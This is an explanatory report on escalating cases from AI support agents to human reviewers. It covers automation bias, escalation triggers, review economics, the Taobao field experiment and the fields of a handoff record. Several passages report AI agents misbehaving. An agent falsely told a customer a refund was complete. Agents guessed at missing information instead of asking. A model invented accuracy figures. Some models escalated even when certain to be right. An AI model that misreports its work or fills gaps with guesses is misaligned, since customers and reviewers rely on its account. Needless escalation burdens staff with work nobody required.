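# Handing cases from AI agents to human staff: what must travel with the case, and how to keep the review from becoming a formality

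## What a handoff is, and what can go wrong for the person who receives it

An AI agent in customer support or claims handling is a program, built around a large language model, that acts on cases as well as discussing them. It looks up the order, applies the policy, issues the refund and closes the case. Companies that use such agents usually keep some cases for people. A *handoff* is the transfer of a case, with whatever information goes along, from the agent to a member of staff, called the *reviewer*. *Escalation* is the decision that a case needs a person. The agent, a supervisor or the customer can make that decision, or a fixed rule can trigger it. The *case record* is everything the reviewer gets: the facts, the actions the agent has already taken, the reason for escalation, anything still open, and often a recommendation.

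A handoff has to connect the customer with a person, not just point them to the help desk. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into programs a computer can run, contains a rubric for deciding whether an agent's reply has made that connection. A live transfer counts, as does a ticket that a human specialist will work on, but a phone number, an email address or a link to a general support page doesn't. That seems the right place to draw the line, since a customer who gets a phone number has to start again with someone who doesn't have the agent's work on the case.

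### The path of a case

In an invented case, a customer writes that a shop charged twice for a £640 furniture order and asks for the second payment back. The shop's AI agent may refund up to £200 on its own. It has started but not finished checking the customer's identity.

Before this customer can get the refund, someone with authority over larger sums must approve it, and someone must finish the identity check. Each of these is a *binding condition*, something staff must settle before the action may go ahead. The double charge is so far only the customer's claim.

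*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's shopping site Taobao divided customer service chats between an AI agent and staff in August 2024. Alibaba gave the agent the standard problems it could attempt, which made up less than a tenth of incoming chats, and staff handled the rest from start to finish. Each of the agent's chats had a designated worker, who could watch it on a separate screen while serving other customers. Algorithms also tracked the agent's progress and flagged chats that looked likely to fail. Workers took over and completed a chat when it was flagged or when they judged it necessary.

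The agent can also start the process itself. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes a design for workspaces that people and agents share. In this design, an agent without enough basis to decide declares that it is abstaining and gives a category of reason, such as insufficient evidence, a conflict of policies or a limit of authority. A coordinating program records the abstention and escalates the case to the right person or group. The furniture refund would certainly fall under limit of authority, and arguably also under insufficient evidence.

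### Takeover and approval

In a *takeover*, the reviewer finishes the work the agent began. In an *approval*, the reviewer accepts, changes or rejects a decision the agent has prepared. The furniture case could arrive as a takeover ("please continue with this customer") or as an approval ("refund £640: approve?").

Takeovers fail mostly because information is lost. Suppose the agent's summary mentions the double charge and the £640 but leaves out the identity check. A careful reviewer looks up the payments, sees two charges, and sends the money, possibly to somebody who has broken into the real customer's account. The reviewer's judgement was sound, but they had no reason to suspect that a fact was missing. Current products allow this to happen. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) note in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* that three commercial platforms for building agents, Copilot Studio, Intercom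 Fin and Agentforce, pass the history or a summary to a person without testing whether the person has understood it.

Approvals mostly fail through deference. Here every relevant fact may be on the screen, including a payment log in which the second "charge" is only a temporary hold that the bank will release by itself. But the agent's recommendation is on the screen too, neatly worded and probably right, like the forty before it, and the reviewer clicks. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe this as "approval fatigue": people who approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they are approving. (Much of their evidence concerns programmers who supervise coding agents, so its application to a refund queue is an extrapolation, though not a wild one.)

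The two categories overlap. A takeover usually comes with the agent's opinion of the problem, which the reviewer can defer to, and an approval screen can leave out a fact. Still, anyone repairing a bad process needs to know which failure they are looking at, because a fuller case record doesn't help a reviewer who has stopped reading it.

### Bainbridge and the leftover tasks

Both problems are much older than language models. Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that designers automate because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. The remaining tasks are essentially watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

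Taking over is hard because operators decide from a running picture of the process rather than from raw data. They build that picture from earlier predictions and decisions, which takes time. Operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in quickly acts on what Bainbridge called "minimum information". A reviewer who opens the furniture case without having followed it, while the customer waits in the chat, is in much the same position.

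Watching is also hard because even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Managers sometimes try to force attention by requiring a written log, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers are likely to fill in a compulsory comment box beside an "approve" button just as inattentively. She thought it a worse problem that the company installs the machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. This is less of a problem in customer support, where a reviewer with a few minutes and access to the payment log can often check whether a refund is due. She also warned that unused skills fade, which matters for any team that mostly approves cases.

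Later researchers called the running picture *situation awareness*: noticing what matters in a situation, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) writes that people who monitor automation lose this awareness because of poor displays, lapses of vigilance and a lack of mental engagement. Endsley adds that the better and more extensive the automation, the less likely its overseers are to know the critical facts and be able to take control. In support work, a reviewer who pulls a case from a queue never had the picture to begin with, unlike a pilot who loses it. The Taobao workers could at least look in on a chat before they took it over. Reviewers who can't do that have to get the whole picture from the case record.

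### Automation bias and its two errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system's recommendation, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. It produces two kinds of mistake. An *error of commission* is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when the reviewer approves the £640 although the payment log shows a single completed charge. An *error of omission* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the reviewer never looks at the unfinished identity check in the record because the agent raised no warning about it. Errors of omission are probably harder to design against, because the screen shows nothing for the reviewer to disagree with.

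In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) reserve the word "bias" for cases in which contrary evidence was available to the person. On that definition, the reviewer whose summary left out the identity check made a mistake but showed no bias. They also suggest that the concept excludes errors due to an unreasonable workload, which shifts the blame to whoever set the workload. They distinguish a weak form of bias, in which people don't consult the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which people know of it and follow the machine anyway. Putting the payment log next to the recommendation might help with the weak form, but not with the strong form, in which the reviewer has already seen the log.

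Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake through *algorithm aversion*, the habit of rejecting automated advice after seeing it go wrong, even where the system does better than the person. A high *override rate* (the share of all recommendations that reviewers change, rightly or wrongly) could therefore mean that reviewers are good at catching errors or just that they distrust the system.

*Complacency*, which is closely related to automation bias, means watching a system less closely when it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that it appears when other tasks compete with the automation for people's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, report that the literature remains divided on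 whether complacency and automation bias are distinct, and they treat the terms as interchangeable. For convenience, this report uses "complacency" for the lapse in watching and "automation bias" for the decision that may follow from it.

### The simulated-flight experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) is the classic measurement of how people do the same task with and without a computer's help. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention, while also watching a map and a set of gauges. Over eight trials of a little more than eight minutes each, 100 events required them to press a button.

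Half the students also had a message panel that announced events and recommended a response. They were told that the panel could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. The experimenters had set the panel to miss six events and to give a wrong instruction on six others.

On the six silent events, students with the panel missed an average of 2.44 (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). When the panel gave a wrong instruction, students obeyed it an average of 3.92 times out of six (65%), even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them obeyed all six times, and only one never did. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported the same three percentages from the published article. The 3% slightly understates the misses, because on silent events the experimenters counted any button press, right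 or wrong, as noticing. They scored both groups this way, so the comparison still holds.

The students relied on the panel without fully trusting it. It announced 94% of events, but the students who used it guessed, on average, that it announced about 81%. Both kinds of error were more common among students who felt that the panel let them off-load responsibility (the correlation was 0.44 for errors of omission and 0.66 for errors of commission).

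Skitka reports that, over all 100 events, students gave 88.67 correct responses with the panel and 83.68 without it. The abstract of the 1999 article says that the students without a panel did better, which was clearly true on the twelve events rigged so that the panel failed, but not overall. Students with the panel gave about six fewer correct responses on those twelve events and about eleven more on the 88 ordinary ones. Whether the same trade-off is acceptable in a refund queue depends on how much harm each error does, and six skipped identity checks could easily do more harm than eleven missed map markers.

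The participants were students earning course credit who also had a joystick to manage, so 65% is not a reliable estimate for a claims department. More recent measurements are a better guide there. Skitka then tested some obvious remedies on 144 more students in the same simulator. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error, and neither did telling people in training that they must verify every instruction or printing the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omissions.

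### Why there is a person in the process at all

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons policymakers might require a person in an automated decision, and several are unrelated to accuracy. Anyone designing a review has to know which reasons apply, because different reasons require different kinds of review.

The obvious reason to hand a case to a person is to correct errors. Michigan's unemployment agency once used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud, in many cases with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of those automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of the accusations that a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap isn't a clean measure of the reviewers' effect, but it suggests that reviewers can help a great deal and still miss many errors. To correct errors,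 reviewers need time, evidence and the freedom to disagree. The natural measure of this kind of review is the *catch rate*, the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects.

A case may also be handed off because the agent lacks the authority to decide it. The furniture shop lets only people approve refunds above £200, and that rule would apply even if the agent were always right. The reviewer must have the authority to approve the £640 refund and must decide before the money is paid. Checking a sample of refunds a week later might be enough to find errors, but it can't replace prior approval.

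Someone must also be accountable for the decision. Zhu and colleagues argue that this person needs an understanding suited to the responsibility, access to the evidence, authority to decide and a chance to respond. A reviewer who has the responsibility without the control is in what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where the nearest human takes the blame for the system. It is doubtful that assigning responsibility makes people check more. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that professional pilots who felt accountable double-checked the automation more often in simulated flights and made fewer errors. But performance did not change significantly when the experimenters imposed accountability. Careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

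Finally, some customers want a person. Wang and colleagues found that at Taobao, ratings fell substantially for the chats open to the agent, although the share of customers who came back with the same problem within a week hardly changed. Only 17% of all chats in the experiment were rated, but the customers who did respond seem to have minded something besides an unsolved problem. A customer like that needs a staff member to take over and write back, because an approval the customer never sees changes nothing for them, however careful the reviewer is.

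## Deciding which cases to hand over, and when

The furniture refund has to go to a person because of its size. Most cases are less clear. Out of thousands of chats the agent could finish alone, companies have to identify the ones it shouldn't while a person can still help. They rely on a handful of triggers, each of which misses some cases that need a person and hands over some that don't.

### Requests, limits and permissions

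The clearest trigger for a handover is a customer asking for a person. A list of phrases catches "speak to a human", and a language model can catch less direct requests such as "is anybody actually there?" The more serious error is for the agent to avoid the request by offering another troubleshooting step. The opposite error is to transfer a customer who types "agent" before saying anything else, which gives staff a case with no information about the problem. Asking one question about the problem before the transfer fixes this, but asking three makes it too hard to reach a person. Where the law gives customers a right to reach a person, the request alone must be enough to trigger the handover.

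Fixed rules cover amounts and topics. Ordinary software can enforce a limit on amounts without relying on the model's judgement, so such limits are among the most dependable triggers. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* gives an example in which an agent proposes a credit above one limit, which sends it to a reviewer. The reviewer changes the amount to one above a second limit, so another reviewer has to join. A limit on each payment fails if somebody splits a £640 refund into four of £160, so the limit should apply to the total refunded on an order. Topic rules misfire more often. They can flag "My lawyer friend recommended this sofa" because it mentions a lawyer, though nobody needs to review it, and miss "the leg snapped and my son hit his head", which needs a person at once but contains no obvious keyword.

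A missing permission is harder to detect because it may not show until the agent is halfway through the work. *AgentAbstain* (2026) uses 263 paired tasks to test whether agents hold back when they should. In 63% of the pairs, the reason to hold back was visible before the agent did anything, and in the other 37% it emerged only as the agent used its tools. The designers chose those proportions, so they aren't an estimate for real support work. A check at the start of a case would miss the reasons that emerge later. The benchmark also sorts its 541 tools into those that look something up, those that verify something and those that commit to an action, which suggests that a better place for the check is immediately before any tool that commits. The furniture shop's agent could read the payment log freely, but the refund tool would not run until the identity check had a result.

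A timeout or a crash can also set off this trigger, so CHAP requires that an agent's deliberate "I should not decide this" be distinguishable from such failures. Otherwise an outage in the payment system could send reviewers a hundred cases that needed an engineer.

### Signs that the agent is failing

Repetition is a warning sign that is easy to detect. Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, proposes a monitoring program that hands the task to a person when the agent keeps making the same tool call with the same inputs, for instance three times, or takes unusually long. The rule is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Xu's agent succeeded in 83.6% of runs with the monitor and 75.8% without it, but only 3 of the 517 monitored runs ended in a handoff, so handoffs can't explain the 44 extra successes. The rule would also trigger an unnecessary handoff when an agent has good reason to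 keep checking a slow bank transfer, and it would miss an agent that fails in a new way each time.

Repetition by the customer may be a better sign that a case needs escalating than repetition by the agent. One task in *SCOPE* uses the policy that an agent should escalate once a customer has raised the same unresolved request three times, even in different words. Messages that add new information, a new question or a new constraint don't count. The policy is short, but a program that applies it has to be built with some care. When models had to judge whether an agent's last reply had escalated exactly when the policy required it, gpt-5.4-nano, a small model, got 56% right when simply given the policy, and gpt-5.5 with high reasoning effort got 89%. With the policy broken into narrow questions and the counting left to ordinary code, gpt-5.4-nano reached 82% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 91%.

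Low confidence is a natural reason for a language model to hand over a case, but the model's own report of how sure it is can be unreliable. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) cite studies that found such reports poorly *calibrated*, meaning that a stated 90% doesn't correspond to being right 90% of the time. In their own work on content moderation, asking the model to reason step by step inflated its confidence further. They instead trained a small statistical model on past cases to predict whether the language model's decision was right. It uses both the confidence the language model reported and the probabilities it assigned to its possible answers.

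Their language model can also answer "inconclusive" when evidence is missing or the policy doesn't cover the case. Cases that lack evidence go to senior reviewers, while gaps in the policy prompt a change to the guidelines. Support teams could do the same, since one edit to the refund policy would save staff from repeatedly settling the same kind of case. No confidence score works well when an agent misreads the payment log but reports high confidence.

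Customer frustration is the most popular trigger and probably the hardest to measure. In *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024) compared keyword rules, open-source sentiment tools and a language model on chats from a deployed system. The language model did best, with a 16% relative improvement in F1, a score that combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of frustrated customers found. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a triage agent for a regulated business. Automated and human ratings agreed 76–92% of the time on objective criteria, but only about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy and frustration. Despite the weaker agreement on these qualities, precision and recall for the agent's handoffs both exceeded 90%, meaning that few handoffs were unnecessary and few necessary ones were missed.

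Much of the damage is done, though, by the time a customer sounds angry. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi et al., 2026) tests agents on simulated customers who may leave if an agent asks unnecessary questions or makes too little progress. When one program played the customers, the best agent completed 78.6% of tasks on average, but it succeeded on all three attempts for only 66.5% of tasks. When a different program played them, the best figures were 55.9% and 32.2%. Unnecessary questions are easy to count, so a monitor that counted them might flag a case before the customer became angry.

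The remaining trigger is a supervisor who watches the chat and steps in. Supervisors can notice trouble that no rule covers, but only while they are watching, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention applies here too. They may also take over chats that the agent would have finished well.

### Early attempts to predict the transfer

Before language-model agents, researchers treated the timing of a handoff as a labelling problem. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Time to Transfer*, trained a neural network on Taobao sales chats to mark each message as "normal" or "transferable". The network used message length, rare words and emotional tone. It also compared each message with earlier ones, because a customer who repeats a question has usually not had an answer.

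The lasting contribution of Liu and colleagues may be their scoring method, which gives partial credit that shrinks with distance from the right message. Standard measures treat a transfer one message too early as a complete mistake. If the right moment is the sixth message and the system transfers at the fifth, the standard F1 score is 0, while theirs is 0.61, 0.88 or 0.95, depending on how much tolerance the company sets. Another setting lets a company penalise early transfers more heavily if it is short of staff, or late ones if it is worried about losing customers.

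A follow-up by Liu, Song and colleagues (2021), *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff and Service Satisfaction*, predicted transfers and customer satisfaction together. Annotators marked messages as transferable for three reasons: an explicit request, negative emotion or an unsatisfactory answer. They marked about 7% of messages in 10,000 chats about clothes. Chats in which the marked messages came later tended to have lower ratings. This is consistent with late handoffs annoying people, but a customer who is still unhappy near the end of a chat will rate it badly anyway. Both networks learned to reproduce annotators' opinions about when to transfer, so their results don't show whether a transfer would have helped.

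### Whether language-model agents escalate when they should

An agent that can act can also decide for itself to stop and ask. Testing this requires a scoring scheme that doesn't count every transfer as a failure, since that would reward guessing. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) lists "appropriately transferred" as a separate outcome from success, partial success and failure.

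*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask for missing information or guess. It used 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary pieces of information removed, made vague or contradicted. Agents could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about a real gap. Four leading models of early 2026 solved 86–91% of the database tasks within three attempts when given all the information, but only 5–39% when they had to work out what to ask. On the programming tasks, their success rates fell from 67–85% to 1–9%.

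Those drops exaggerate how badly the agents behaved, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. The share of gaps each agent asked about is a fairer measure, but the results were still poor. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14% of the gaps, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59%, though only 36% of Gemini's questions were relevant. Without access to the database, Claude identified 11% of the gaps from the task description, which is further reason to check for missing permissions during the work as well as before it. A support agent that fills gaps with plausible assumptions could treat an unfinished identity check as finished, although newer models may well ask better questions and handling a refund differs from working on a code base.

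*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested when models choose to hand over a decision. Eight models made predictions about hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences. Each model was told how accurate predictions of that kind usually are, then chose whether to act on its answer or escalate. The estimated accuracy at which a model would escalate half the time was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two other models it was above 100%, so they would mostly escalate even when certain to be right. Neither size nor model family predicted this threshold. A company that swaps one model for another may therefore send its reviewers many more or many fewer cases without having changed any policy.

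Some models made better escalation decisions when told how bad a wrong answer is compared with an escalation. If a wrong answer is four times as bad, the model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly 62% of the time without this information and 64% with it. When it also had time to reason, it reached 79%, and GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 87% with the same help. Further training on worked examples made the Qwen model almost perfect, but when the researchers removed the statement of accuracy, it made up accuracy figures and fell to about 84%.

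Models can be taught the arithmetic, but knowing how often they are wrong is harder for them. When models weren't told their accuracy, they overestimated it in 66% of the model-condition combinations tested. A company would do better to use its own closed cases to measure the agent's error rate and set the handover threshold in code than to ask the agent to judge.

### When a review is worth its cost

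Suppose the agent's proposed decision is wrong with probability *p*, and a wrong decision that goes through costs the company *L*. Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. A review costs *r* and catches a share *c* of the wrong decisions, so with a review the company expects to pay *r* + *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*. The review is the cheaper option when

*c* × *p* × *L* > *r*

or in words, when catch rate × chance of error × loss exceeds the cost of the review.

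Suppose the furniture shop's agent gets 4% of refunds wrong, reviewers catch 60% of those errors, a review costs £3.50 in staff time, and a wrong refund loses the whole amount. Reviewing the £640 order saves 0.6 × 0.04 × £640 = £15.36 on average, well above the cost of the review. Reviewing a £50 order saves only £1.20, so it isn't worth it. The break-even point is about £146, so on these figures the shop's £200 limit is a little too high.

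The catch rate matters as much as the other terms, but people leave it out. If reviewers click through and catch only one error in ten, reviewing the £640 refund saves £2.56, which is less than the review costs. The rule that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use omits the catch rate, which amounts to assuming that the reviewer is always right. It would send the shop's reviewers every refund above £87.50, and the shop would lose money on each review of a refund between £87.50 and £146. Bachar and colleagues make the same assumption. In their moderation work, a review cost about 64% as much as an undetected mistake, so even a perfect reviewer would be worth the money only on cases that the model was more likely than not to get wrong.

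A takeover needs a slightly different calculation, because the person redoes the decision instead of checking it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives one for a junior model that can pass its task to a more reliable senior model, and the same reasoning applies to people. At the end of the task, escalation is worthwhile when the senior's chance of being right minus the junior's, multiplied by the loss from a wrong decision, exceeds the cost of escalating. If staff decide 98% of £640 refunds correctly and the agent 96%, a takeover is worth up to £12.80. If staff are no more accurate than the agent, it has no value by this measure. Escalating earlier is easier to justify because it also saves the cost of the junior's remaining work.

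The 4% is an average, and the rule is more useful when *p* varies with the case. A £50 refund with a 15% chance of error passes, at £4.50. Repetition and low confidence are useful because they mark cases in which *p* is probably well above the average. The loss can also exceed the refund amount, for instance when the shop wrongly refuses a refund and the customer never comes back. A careful version of the sum would also subtract the harm reviewers do by changing correct decisions, and would allow for the limited number of reviews a team can do in a day. Whatever the result, the agent still has to hand over any case that exceeds its authority.

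### What happened after the handoff at Taobao

The cost rule takes the value of human help as given, but the experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how much that value depends on why and when a person steps in. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 customer service workers to supervise the AI agent alongside their ordinary chats and 345 to work without it. Using data from 680,676 chats, the researchers compared how each group's results changed between the first two weeks of August 2024 and the 17 days after the agent's introduction on 15 August.

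Across all chats, introducing the agent shortened conversations by 3.2%, with no significant change in ratings or repeat contacts. Chats open to the agent were 16.8% shorter, and their ratings fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale. The share of those customers who came back within a week rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could have been chance. When the researchers recalculated by the hour instead of by the day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant, so the agent may have left a few more problems unsolved than the main result suggests.

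The programs that monitored the agent flagged a chat for *technical* escalation when the request had drifted outside what the agent could handle, and for *emotional* escalation when the customer's language showed signs of frustration or doubt. The researchers evaluated both kinds of escalation, voluntary takeovers, and chats that the agent finished alone by pairing 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats that staff in the other group had handled from the start.

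| Route | Agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 4,879 (44%) | 19% longer | no clear change | no clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 954 (9%) | 41% longer | up 6 points | down 0.93 |
| Worker stepped in | 1,362 (12%) | 10% longer | down 3 points (weak evidence) | down 0.52 |
| No escalation | 3,874 (35%) | 65% shorter | no clear change | down 0.86 |

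(The durations are the researchers' reading of a regression on logarithms, which is inexact for large changes. Converted properly, the 41% becomes about 50% and the 65% about 48%.)

After a technical escalation, workers repaired the agent's failure, but the chat was longer. In one annotated conversation, a customer had paid 653 and received a refund of 598, and the agent answered that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. The worker who took over found that the refund had left out a service fee, and returned the fee.

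Emotional escalations went badly, and Wang and colleagues think this was partly because workers tried less hard. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages after these takeovers, against about 10 after other kinds. They were also less active in seeking information and offering solutions, according to a language model's ratings of the transcripts. The model rated 44% of them as proactive, compared with about 57% after other takeovers, but its ratings showed no difference in empathy. The researchers suggest that workers give up on a customer who seems beyond recovery. The differences are real but modest, with workers sending about a tenth fewer messages. Workers also had a smaller share of the conversation (43% of exchanges, against 60–65%), but this is weaker evidence of low effort, since anyone who joins late will have a smaller share.

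Emotional escalations clustered towards the end of chats, after customers' irritation had built up, whereas technical escalations and voluntary takeovers came much earlier. An alarm triggered by signs of frustration can only go off once the customer is already frustrated. Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention keeps a chat recoverable. This is plausible and agrees with the 2021 finding about late transfers on the same platform, but nobody varied the timing at random.

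The matching has a similar weakness. Alibaba assigned workers at random, but the course of each chat determined its type of escalation. The researchers matched chats on twelve characteristics, including the problem category, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's record. They couldn't match on how the customer's mood would change during the chat. An agent's chat in which the customer became upset is therefore paired with one that only began the same way, and some of the 0.93-point drop probably reflects customers nobody would have pleased. Workers who stepped in voluntarily may likewise have picked chats they thought they could save.

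Customers whose chats never reached a person (the bottom row of the table) came back no more often than others, yet they rated the service almost as harshly as the angry customers did. When each route's drop in ratings is weighted by its number of chats, roughly two thirds of the total drop comes from chats in which no trigger fired. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how the agent communicates. If they are right, better triggers would reverse only a minority of the drop, and an agent that communicates better might reverse more. Alibaba built this agent in May 2024, and current models write much better, so the size of the drop may differ for newer agents.

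### Specialised supervisors or mixed roles

The workers who supervised the agent also did slightly better on the chats it never touched. Those chats became 1.8% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.09. Activity logs show that workers switched away from each of these chats a little less often and spent about six seconds less on other things, which may explain the improvement. The gain per chat is tiny, but these chats made up 94% of the total, so on average it outweighs the much larger drop on the 6% that involved the agent, although the combined effect on ratings is too small to distinguish from zero.

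This gain is the main argument for mixed roles, in which the same people supervise the agent and handle ordinary cases. Wang and colleagues weigh it against the likely benefits of specialists, who might notice a chat going badly sooner and step in more willingly. But specialists would lose touch with ordinary cases, much as Bainbridge's operators lost their manual skills, and would spend their days with customers the agent had already annoyed. These points about specialists are untested, because every supervisor in the experiment had a mixed role.

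The balance probably depends on how much of the work the agent does. If the two effects on ratings stayed the same size, they would cancel out when the agent handled about 18% of chats. Above that share, the benefit of mixed roles would no longer make up for the unhappy customers. This is a crude projection, but many companies now want agents to handle far more than that, so the Taobao result gives them only a weak argument for leaving supervision as a side task. Wang and colleagues also suggest training the monitoring program to recognise a deteriorating chat sooner, a cheaper fix to try before reorganising anyone's job.

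## What information must travel with the case

If the case record leaves something out, the reviewer has to look for it or decide without it. Looking takes time, but a decision made without the missing information can do much more harm than the delay.

### A record that leads to a second refund

Suppose the furniture shop's agent hands over its customer with this note: "Customer charged twice for £640 sofa and is frustrated. Refund exceeds my limit. Recommend refunding £640." The reviewer opens the payment log, sees two payments of £640 and refunds one. But the other was still pending, and the agent had asked the payment provider to cancel it shortly before the handoff. The provider cancels it the next day, so the customer ends up paying nothing for the sofa.

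The reviewer even looked at the log, which is more than some would do. The log listed payments, though, and a request to the provider isn't a payment. A full record of the same case might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Customer's request | "You've taken £640 twice for my sofa. I want the second one back." |
| Facts and sources | Payment log, 10:41: one payment of £640 complete, another of £640 pending. Order system, 10:41: one sofa, £640. Customer's claim, unverified: both payments have left the bank account. |
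| Actions and their effects | 10:52: agent asked the payment provider to cancel the pending payment. No answer yet. If the provider agrees, the customer gets the £640 back without a refund. The shop has issued no refund. |
| Failed attempts | 10:44: agent sent an identity code to the phone number on the account. Customer did not enter it, said the number was old and offered a new one. Agent did not use the new number. |
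| Promises | 10:54: "You'll hear from us by 5 pm tomorrow." Agent promised no money. |
| Reason for escalation | Amount exceeds the agent's £200 limit; identity check unfinished. |
| Binding conditions | Identity check: open. Approval from someone with authority above £200: open. Provider's answer on the cancellation: open. |
| Deadline | Reply to the customer by 5 pm tomorrow. |
| Uncertainty | Will the pending payment complete, or will the bank release it? Is the writer the account holder? |
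| Recommendation (agent's opinion) | Wait for the provider. If it refuses and the payment completes, finish the identity check and refund £640. |

A reviewer can read this in about a minute.

### What each field is for

The case should include the customer's own words, because a paraphrase can present an open question as settled. For example, a customer who bought a sofa might look at their bank statement and write, "You've taken £640 twice." Paraphrasing this as "customer charged twice" turns the customer's reading of the statement into a finding. The exact wording also shows what would satisfy the customer. This customer wants the second payment back, so cancelling that payment would be enough, whereas "I want my money back" might mean they want to return the sofa.

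Each fact needs a source and a time, and anything unchecked needs to be labeled as unchecked. The time matters because a payment that was pending at 10:41 may be complete by the afternoon. If a record mixes log entries with the customer's claims without distinguishing them, reviewers have to check everything, and on a busy day they will probably skip the checks.

Each action listed in the handoff needs its effects listed with it, including effects still to come. A list of completed refunds would have left out the cancellation request, since no money had moved. The line "the shop has issued no refund" is necessary even if it looks redundant, because without it a reviewer can't tell whether the shop issued no refund or issued one that nobody recorded.

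A record of failed attempts saves the reviewer from repeating them, and sometimes it is evidence. A customer who can't receive a code at the number on the account and offers a new number may have changed phones, but someone who had broken into the account would do the same. A reviewer who doesn't know about the first attempt might send a code to the new number, and the identity check would pass either way.

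The record should include promises word for word. A reviewer who doesn't know about a promise can break it by accident, and a paraphrase can confuse a promise to answer by 5 pm with a promise to pay by 5 pm.

The reason for escalation determines what the reviewer checks. If an agent escalates a case because it has not finished an identity check, but the record gives only the amount, £640, the reviewer will probably consider whether that amount is reasonable and then approve it without finishing the check.

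Binding conditions should be in a separate list, with each marked open or settled. In a paragraph, "identity check in progress" can look like background, and a summary may omit it. A list also lets ordinary software enforce the conditions by disabling the refund button while any are open. The deadline should appear near the list because it can conflict with an open condition. If the provider hasn't answered by 5 pm, the shop should still write to the customer, but it should not send the money just to have something to report.

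An agent's uncertainty is most useful when it is stated as something the reviewer can check, such as "The bank may release the second payment by itself." A figure like "85% sure" is of little use because the confidence that models report is often poorly calibrated.

The recommendation comes last, with a label that marks it as the agent's opinion. If "refund due" appears among the facts, a reviewer may take it for something the agent looked up. (Whether to show the recommendation at once or only after the reviewer has formed a view is a separate choice.)

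Some information should not be put in front of the reviewer. *CHAP* lists questions that an auditor should be able to answer later, such as who delegated the task, which version of the agent produced the proposal and which data sources it cited. A reviewer deciding a refund rarely needs those answers on the screen. Intercom's guide to handing over conversations from the Fin agent, *Escalate to a human*, advises companies to keep credentials and unnecessary personal data out of the handoff note, because any colleague with access to the conversation can read it. *CHAP* recommends pointing to sensitive material in a separate, encrypted store instead of copying it into a permanent log.

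### Transcript, recent messages, summary or fields

Instead of the ten fields, a company could send the whole chat, its last few messages, or a one-paragraph summary. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) compared these formats in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, using a set of 1,039 tasks called HSC-Bench. The receivers were six language models, not people, so the results bear only indirectly on human reviewers.

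In 739 of the tasks, GPT-5 did the first part of some fictional work and another model continued it. In one group, the first agent had dealt with an order, often changing the delivery address, and the second had to handle the rest and report the order's status. Each task had 8 to 17 yes-or-no requirements, such as keeping to an earlier choice or listing a completed action as complete. GPT-4.1 prepared a structured record of facts, commitments, past actions and remaining work. The researchers compared this record with the recent messages, cut to the same length.

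Structured fields raised the average share of requirements met for five of the six receivers, by 3 to 8 percentage points. For the sixth, Kimi K2, the average fell by 3 points, mostly because it did worse on the order tasks. The full history beat the structured record for all six. The researchers tested prose summaries only on GPT-5.4, which gives the fullest comparison:

| What GPT-5.4 received | Requirements met | Tasks with every requirement met |
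|---|---|---|
| Prose summary | 87.3% | 42.8% |
| Recent messages | 89.7% | 44.7% |
| Structured record | 92.8% | 52.1% |
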